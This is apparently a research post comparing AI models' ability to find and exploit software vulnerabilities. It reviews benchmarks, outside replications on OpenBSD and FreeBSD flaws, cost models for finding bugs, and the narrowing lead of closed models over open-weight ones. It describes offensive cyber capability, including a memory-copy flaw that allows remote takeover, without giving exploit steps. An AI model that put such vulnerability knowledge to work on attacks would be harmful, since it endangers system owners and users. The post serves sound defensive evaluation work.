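### What a new vulnerability does prove

Anthropic still had good reason to look for new vulnerabilities instead of relying on benchmarks, because a benchmark made of known flaws may partly test a model's memory. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit known flaws in Linux, it sometimes referred to published instructions for the same flaw. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model was given a description of one flaw in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and failed to exploit it. The model then recalled a different flaw from the following year and used that instead.

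A model cannot have memorised the location of an unpublished flaw, so one confirmed new vulnerability proves that the model, with its harness and the help it received, can find one.

Published successes are nearly enough for some decisions. OpenAI gives a model its highest cybersecurity rating, Critical, if it can build working zero-day attacks on many well-protected critical systems without human help. A handful of well-documented successes on different systems would come close to meeting that definition, no matter how many other runs failed. An attacker also needs only one attack that works. The failures matter more for estimating what an attacker would have to spend, or for deciding which of two models a defender should buy.

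The older benchmarks had also become too easy to distinguish the best models. According to hugobowne's summary, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both had perfect Cybench scores. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym was close to its practical limit too, because its instructions don't make clear that the model must use the flaw described. If any flaw counts, the best models cause a crash in at least 95% of tasks. In April Anthropic had no public test hard enough to measure how well Mythos Preview could build attacks, but two became available within weeks.

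### Tests that count the failures

Organisations outside Anthropic also found a large advance. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated computer networks for models to attack. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on another network, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment.

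ExploitBench uses 41 vulnerabilities that Google has fixed in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. Each model receives the vulnerable version and the patch, works in the same harness and has 300 turns to build an attack (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*). Software then grades how far the model got on a scale of 16 abilities, the last of which is running any code the attacker likes. ExploitGym is broader, with 898 old vulnerabilities and a two-hour limit for each. Each model runs in the harness that its developer recommends, so the results compare combinations of model and harness.

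| Test | Limit per attempt | Complete successes, Opus 4.6 | Complete successes, Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 100 million tokens | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| ExploitBench | 300 turns | 0 of 41 | 21 of 41 |
| ExploitGym | Two hours | 15 of 898 | 157 of 898 |

(A token is a short piece of text, and companies charge for their models by the token.)

The three tests hold constant several things that vary from one list of findings to the next. The testers give every model the same targets and the same limit on effort, decide in advance what counts as success, and count failed attempts. A company can't improve its score by hiring more people to check the results or by choosing an easier program to search.

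The tests were not fully independent of Anthropic, which supported the development of both exploit benchmarks and ran its own models on them. The makers of ExploitBench checked the transcripts from that benchmark. Anthropic also quotes XBOW, a security company that called Mythos Preview "a significant step up" on its own benchmark of website attacks. This evidence is weaker because Epoch AI could not confirm how XBOW's benchmark works.

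Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Anthropic gave testers two versions of Mythos Preview under the same name, which caused some of the confusion over how it compared with GPT-5.5. The early version was about as good as GPT-5.5, and the one that Glasswing partners received in April was clearly better. When AISI tested a newer version, it completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be chance.

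### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The outside tests mostly measure how well the model builds attacks, while a list of vulnerabilities measures how well it finds flaws. In ExploitBench and ExploitGym, the model receives the flaw's location and has to build an attack. Pesoli and colleagues point out that this removes much of the difficulty of discovery, where a model may waste hundreds of runs before it looks in the right place. Epoch AI concluded in June that Mythos Preview was a major advance at building attacks. It was much less sure that the model was a major advance at finding flaws on a fixed budget, because earlier models were already good at this and spending had risen so much.

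The best evidence on finding flaws comes from a test in the companion post. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, then graded the worst crash the model could cause on a five-level severity scale. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the lowest two grades. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each caused between 150 and 275 in those grades, depending on whether the counts for the two grades overlap. Mythos Preview also took full control of ten programs, while neither older model got beyond the third grade.

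On the same targets with the same number of runs, Mythos Preview caused two to four times as many crashes. This gain is substantial but far smaller than the twelvefold rise in Firefox, where the harness, the staff and probably the spending also changed. It is only a rough guide to the model's own contribution, because a crash is not always a vulnerability and the gain could be larger for flaws that are hard to find.

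Epoch AI also thinks that Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms than earlier models and judges severity better. This may matter more to the people who receive its reports than a longer list of findings, because checking reports costs much more than searching for vulnerabilities. A count of published vulnerabilities does not show this advantage because it includes only the reports that passed the check.

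### How the companies report their results

Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1, a later model, lists ExploitBench, ExploitGym, the Firefox 147 test and the crash test among its cybersecurity evaluations. All four give each model a fixed set of tasks, so they are a better basis for comparing models than a selection of discoveries is.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test on which Mythos Preview had fully succeeded with only about half the flaws in May. OpenAI allowed five attempts per flaw and warned that the score may be too high because the model could have seen these flaws in training. It therefore built a new version of the test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently (*Path to Astra*, 2026). While working on those, the model found two zero-days and used them in an attack.

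OpenAI's experts also asked the model to break into a browser and an operating system, and were not allowed to give it any ideas. It had web access and up to 64 helper agents. It broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts noticed that their copy lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official version took another 12 hours. The model broke into the operating system in no more than 12 hours. OpenAI described the harness and the human role more fully than most companies, but it did not report the cost of either search or the number of attempts.

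The card's most useful results on real software come from Irregular, an AI security company. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a test that gives a model a goal on current software or hardware without planting a flaw for it to find. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found several zero-days, much the same kind of discovery as in a showcase, but the test results include the 140 challenges it failed. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest group. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully protected target, whereas OpenAI's experts did. The difference may come from the targets or from how much time and help the model had.

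| | Anthropic, Mythos Preview | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| New vulnerabilities | Thousands of candidates, a few described | Several, described in general terms |
| Effort on real software | Runs and dollars for OpenBSD and FFmpeg | Hours and number of agents for two targets |
| Failures on benchmarks | Counted | Counted |
| Failures on real software | Counted in the crash test | Counted in Irregular's test |

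(The Anthropic column combines the system card with the companion post.)

OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the new card as giving it the same Critical rating. Both models meet the threshold, so the rating doesn't distinguish between them.

For Google, Epoch AI used a score of 0% on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of long simulated attacks. The score comes from Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, which is no longer the company's newest model. Irregular told Epoch AI that the results it had collected by June were comparable between companies. The table adds Irregular's later figures for the two OpenAI models, which should be comparable if the test stayed the same.

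| Model | Average success on CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 29.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 36.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% |

Irregular's test of GPT-6 Astra had only ten scenarios, so small differences mean little. Still, a reader can compare four companies' models in one table, which no collection of their published vulnerabilities would allow.

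Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* describes AISI's December test of OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network without a planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Although the two Astra models had the same success rate on finished runs, the median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. AISI also disclosed that a setup error had started the models further inside the network than intended.

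### What a company should publish with its findings

Pesoli and colleagues want anyone who publishes the results of an AI search to fill in 16 fields. The table groups these fields and adds what Anthropic disclosed about the OpenBSD search in April.

| Group | Fields | OpenBSD search |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | Raw candidates, candidates without duplicates, reports submitted, findings accepted | "Several dozen" findings besides the showcased flaw |
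| Quality | Reports reviewed per accepted finding, severity, whether an attack is possible, supporting evidence, state of patches and tests | Details of one flaw |
| People's time | Hours spent on validation, on judging impact and on review by maintainers | None |
| Search effort | Number of runs and cost of failed ones, time to the first useful finding, work on the harness, computing cost | 1,000 runs for under $20,000, with a simple harness |

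The numbers of runs and candidates would be enough to correct the ranking of the two invented labs, and the hours spent on validation would help explain why lab A published only 150. A company can give totals for a whole search without revealing its prompts or how to exploit anything, so the need to keep unpatched flaws secret is no reason to withhold those totals.

Most of the fields describe work that the company does or pays for, so it could record them as it goes. The maintainers' hours are harder to collect because the company doesn't employ them and would have to ask them to log their time on top of reading its reports.

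## The same bugs given to cheaper models

Anthropic did not publish enough about its searches to show whether a cheaper model could have found the same flaws. Within days of the April announcement, outsiders began to test this by giving other models the code that contained two of the flaws. One was the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine. The other had been in FreeBSD's file-sharing server for 17 years. The server copied data from the network into a fixed amount of memory without checking that it would fit, which could let a stranger take control of the machine. Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found this flaw and built a working attack on it without human help.

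### Eight models and two flaws

Aisle, the start-up with a long record of finding bugs in curl and OpenSSL, ran the first test, which Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. The company gave eight small or cheap models only the function (a block of code that does one job) that contained the FreeBSD flaw. It told them in the prompt that the function handles data from the network and that one of the lengths it relies on also comes from the network. Each model answered once, without tools or a way to run the code.

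All eight models found the flaw. They also calculated roughly how much memory was left, so they had identified the actual mistake rather than guessed that something was wrong. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, costs $0.11 per million tokens.

The OpenBSD flaw was much harder because understanding it takes several steps of reasoning about comparisons that give the wrong result when two numbers are very far apart. Only OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b recovered the full reasoning, and it proposed essentially the same fix that OpenBSD's developers had made. Kimi K2 recovered part of the reasoning. Qwen3 32B, which had done well on the FreeBSD flaw, called the OpenBSD code robust. The prompt again helped the models by pointing to the kind of arithmetic involved.

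Aisle also tested models on a short Java snippet that looks like a classic database vulnerability but discards the dangerous input before it can do harm. GPT-OSS-120b wrongly called the code vulnerable, while the smaller GPT-OSS-20b got it right, as did DeepSeek R1 in all four of its runs. Many larger models failed, but newer ones such as Opus 4.6 pass the test, which Aisle first ran in May 2025. Fort calls this pattern jagged, meaning that a model's rank on one security task is a poor guide to its rank on another.

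### A flaw that was no longer there

After Aisle published these results, a reader named Chase Brower gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this a very fair test and ran six of the models three times on each version.

| Model | Right about the flawed code | Right about the repaired code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
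| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Total | 18 of 18 | 6 of 18 |

The two columns correspond to two standard measures of any test, medical ones included:

sensitivity = flawed samples reported as flawed ÷ all flawed samples = 18 ÷ 18 = 100%

specificity = sound samples reported as sound ÷ all sound samples = 6 ÷ 18 ≈ 33%

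The last three models in the table did no better than a program that printed "vulnerable" for every piece of code, which would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. Most of the false alarms depended on a negative length getting past the new check, which is impossible in this code.

Low specificity produces many false reports to check in a large program, because nearly all of the code is sound. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed. At 3,000 tokens per function, GPT-OSS-20b could read them all for about $3. The table shows how many reports somebody would have to check, at half an hour each.

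| Sensitivity | Specificity | Real flaws reported | False alarms | Confirmation rate | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 10 | 6,660 | 0.15% | 3,335 |
| 100% | 99% | 10 | 100 | 9% | 55 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 | 10 | 33% | 7.5 |

A small team would do best with the last row, even though it misses half the flaws. In the first row, a $3 search creates $333,500 of work at $100 an hour.

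Real searches should give better results than the first row, because the prompt probably encouraged the models to look for vulnerabilities, as Fort admits, and a function that has just been repaired looks more suspicious than most. The sample is also tiny. A model that is right only 40% of the time would get three out of three about once in 16 tries, so even GPT-OSS-120b's perfect score is weak evidence.

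### From one function to a whole file

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, objected that Aisle had told the models too much. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) used the same two flaws but simply asked each model to find the vulnerability. The researchers first supplied the whole file and then only the function, with no description of the bug, and ran every model eight times on each.

| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only |
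|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | Unclear | 0 | 1 |

The first three columns count runs in which the model's main finding was in the right place, even if its explanation was incomplete. The last column counts only complete explanations of the OpenBSD flaw, and it leaves out a DeepSeek run that explained the flaw correctly and then concluded that the code was safe. (Semgrep's text and tables disagree about DeepSeek's results on the FreeBSD function.)

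When given the whole file, the models put the right flaw first in only three of 80 runs. Opus 4.6 found the FreeBSD flaw in seven of its eight runs, but only after naming a different bug first. Semgrep concluded that none of the models could find the flaws without "extremely revealing hints". That conclusion fits the OpenBSD flaw much better than the FreeBSD one, which all three flagship models spotted every time they were given the right function.

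Narrowing the code to one function removes most of the work of discovery. OpenBSD has thousands of files, and a searcher has to decide which to read, notice one odd line among many that look just as odd, and check whether code elsewhere already prevents the problem. In Aisle's test, a person had already chosen the code and found the odd line, and had supplied some of the facts needed for the check. Recognising a flaw is easier under those conditions, just as a chess puzzle is easier when the player knows there is a winning move.

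Fort acknowledges that the scores are an upper bound on what these models could do alone, but replies that a good harness also narrows the code before the model receives it. That is reasonable, and Semgrep also got better results by choosing likely targets before giving them to a model. But a harness can't identify in advance which function is flawed, so it has to submit many sound ones too. Most of the cheap models raised false alarms on the repaired function.

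Semgrep's test didn't include Mythos Preview, whose success rate per run on the OpenBSD flaw is unknown. Eight runs are too few to rule out a similar rate for the other models. A model that finds a flaw in 5% of its runs will miss it eight times in a row about two-thirds of the time.

### What the first valid finding costs

Since a cheap model can try more often, success per run is not a fair measure either. Semgrep makes this point itself: needing ten runs is fine if each costs a tenth as much. A better measure is the time or money a team spends before it has its first valid finding, including the time to reject everything that came before. Let *c* be the cost of one run, *r* the average number of reports per run that a person has to check, *v* the cost of checking one, and *p* the chance that a run produces a valid finding. If the runs are independent, it takes 1 ÷ *p* of them on average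 to succeed, so:

average cost of the first valid finding = (*c* + *r* × *v*) ÷ *p*

The next table compares two invented models, with checking at $50 a report.

| | Expensive model | Cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one run | $20 | $1 |
| Chance of a valid finding per run | 5% | 2% |
| Model bill for the first valid finding | $400 | $50 |
| Total cost, with a report to check every two runs | $900 | $1,300 |
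| Total cost, with a report to check every ten runs | $500 | $300 |

On the model bill alone, the cheap model looks eight times better. It becomes the worse choice once people have to check a report from every second run, and the better one again if an automatic test first throws out most of the bad reports. This is the best argument for Fort's view that cheap models can search widely if the system around them is good. The argument fails for flaws that a model almost never detects, because no number of runs is enough when *p* is close to zero.

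Few published tests give all four numbers. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports one of them, from a separate replication in which the security firm Vidoc paid less than $30 per file to scan with Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Scanning a thousand files at close to that price would cost more than the $20,000 Anthropic spent on its OpenBSD runs, so searching with an older public model isn't necessarily cheaper.

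### The system or the model

Fort's article is subtitled "Why the moat is the system, not the model". A moat is an advantage that competitors can't easily copy, and the system is everything that chooses the code, gives the model context, rejects false alarms and prepares a fix. Aisle sells such a system and runs it on models from several companies, including Anthropic. It has a commercial interest in the subtitle's claim, because customers could go straight to the maker of the best model if the model alone decided the results.

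Vidoc's results give it some support. The firm ran its models in OpenCode, an open-source coding harness, and Opus 4.6 identified the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs. The same model had failed all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs. Vidoc may also have guided the model in other ways, so the harness isn't the only possible reason. GPT-5.4 failed in all three of Vidoc's runs, so the choice of model mattered too.

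*Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, by Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, separates the two influences better. Their company, Hacktron, sells AI security testing. They ran eight models in Hacktron's harness, and two of those also in the coding tools that OpenAI and Anthropic supply. The test used 15 vulnerabilities in Fider, a small web application, which its maintainers had fixed after the models' training data ended.

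| Model | Found in Hacktron's harness | Found in its maker's tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 15 | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9 of 15 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 of 15 | Not tested |
| GLM-5.2 | 7 of 15 | Not tested |
| Opus 4.8 | 6 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 6 of 15 | Not tested |
| MiniMax M3 | 3 of 15 | Not tested |

Hacktron's harness helped GPT-5.5 find four more vulnerabilities but helped Opus 4.8 find only one more. Within that harness, the number found ranged from three to 11 depending on the model. This suggests that the model matters at least as much as the harness, and that some models benefit more from a harness than others. Price did not reliably predict performance, since DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 both outperformed the more expensive Opus 4.8. However, one of the three critical flaws was found only by GPT-5.5 and Gemini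 3.5 Flash.

With only 15 flaws in one program, a difference of one or two means little. The scores also measure only the share of real flaws a model found, so a model that raised hundreds of false alarms could still score well.

Aisle's later findings are better evidence for its system than the April test. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* describes how the company searched FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished its own search and the flaw Anthropic showcased had a fix. Aisle found three more vulnerabilities, which FreeBSD's security team confirmed. One could give an attacker on the local network full control of a machine. Fort credits each company with three FreeBSD CVEs and also cites the OpenSSL and curl findings.

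These finds show that a company without Mythos Preview can find serious flaws in code that Anthropic had already searched with it, but not that the two systems are equally good. Fort doesn't give the number of runs, the cost or the hours of checking, and acknowledges that both companies may have unpublished findings. Two different systems are also likely to miss different flaws, so a second search can find new ones even if it is weaker overall. Aisle also employs security specialists, unlike a volunteer project with the same cheap models.

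### Building working attacks

Aisle also did not test building attacks, the ability that most worried Anthropic. Aisle asked the models how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw and got plausible plans, but nobody tried them. When it described a practical obstacle that Mythos Preview had overcome, none of the models found the same solution, though several proposed others. Fort concedes that models like Mythos may have a real lead in building attacks, and claims to match Mythos only at finding flaws.

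Being able to exploit a flaw matters less to defenders than to attackers, as Fort argues, because defenders can fix the flaw without exploiting it. The ability still helps defenders, because they can quickly verify a report that includes a working attack.

A government test in July 2026 found that the best closed models were much better than Kimi K3 at building attacks. The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 when its Chinese developer was about to release it as an open-weight model, which anybody can download, run and modify. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 gained full control with none of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, while the leading closed models, which people can use only through their developers' services, did so with an average of 20.

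That lead did not last long. In August the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, also with open weights. Anthropic tested it on ExploitBench, and it built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. A difference that small could easily be chance. (These figures count single attempts, so they aren't comparable with the number of flaws a model exploits.)

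Anthropic wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting such models, so it has reasons to stress the danger. But the result weakens any claim that Mythos Preview is still unique.

The newest closed models do much better on longer attacks. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks at least once, while GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

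### How far behind open-weight models are

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the gap between open-weight and closed models by finding the earlier closed model that performed about as well. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 from February on 70 short security tasks. On simulated network attacks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. The gap was four to seven months, down from the six to ten AISI measured for most of 2025. CAISI (2026) also judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber ability.

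*Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) applied Epoch AI's combined benchmark score to GLM-5.3 in October. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists the scores.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Epoch AI's cyber score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open weights) | August | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 165 |
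| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | By October | 171 |

Epoch AI and AISI measure the gap differently. Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months counts back from October, when it published the comparison, while AISI counts the time between the two models' releases. By AISI's method, GLM-5.3 was only four or five months behind, which fits the estimate of about four months that The Straits Times attributes to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

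### What a project with little money can do

The price of the model is probably not the main obstacle for a project that can't pay for the best one. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. The difference between Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro was larger, $12.50 against $0.28. At $100 an hour, that saving of about $12 pays for only seven minutes of an engineer's time. A project that chooses the cheaper model therefore loses money overall if its engineers have to read a few extra false alarms.

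One advantage maintainers have over outsiders with bigger budgets is that they already know which functions handle untrusted data and which checks come earlier. Aisle had to write that kind of context into its prompts. Maintainers can start with those functions instead of the whole program, so the FreeBSD result is more relevant to them than to someone scanning unfamiliar code.

Maintainers can also test a model before relying on it. Every project has fixed vulnerabilities in the past, so its maintainers can give the model the code from before and after each fix and calculate the model's sensitivity and specificity on their own software. Recent fixes are best, because older ones may be in the model's training data. Maintainers would learn far more from twenty pairs than from Aisle's single function, and the test would cost a few dollars and take perhaps an afternoon.

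A model that does badly on the repaired code may still be useful if nobody reads its report until it has produced a failing test. When no automatic test can settle whether a flaw is real, a second model from a different company could try to refute the first, as in Microsoft's MDASH. Semgrep found that Opus 4.6 and Qwen did well on different files, and concluded that a mixture of models is safer than one. The OpenBSD flaw suggests that a project should accept help from somebody with a stronger model on old and subtle code, where cheap models mostly fail. Pesoli and colleagues add that defenders shouldn't depend entirely on a few companies for access, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that a project has already downloaded.

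Attackers can download the same models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users hadn't yet received them. A small project can reduce this risk without paying for a model by publishing the fix for a serious flaw as close as possible to the release that contains it, as the curl team does.
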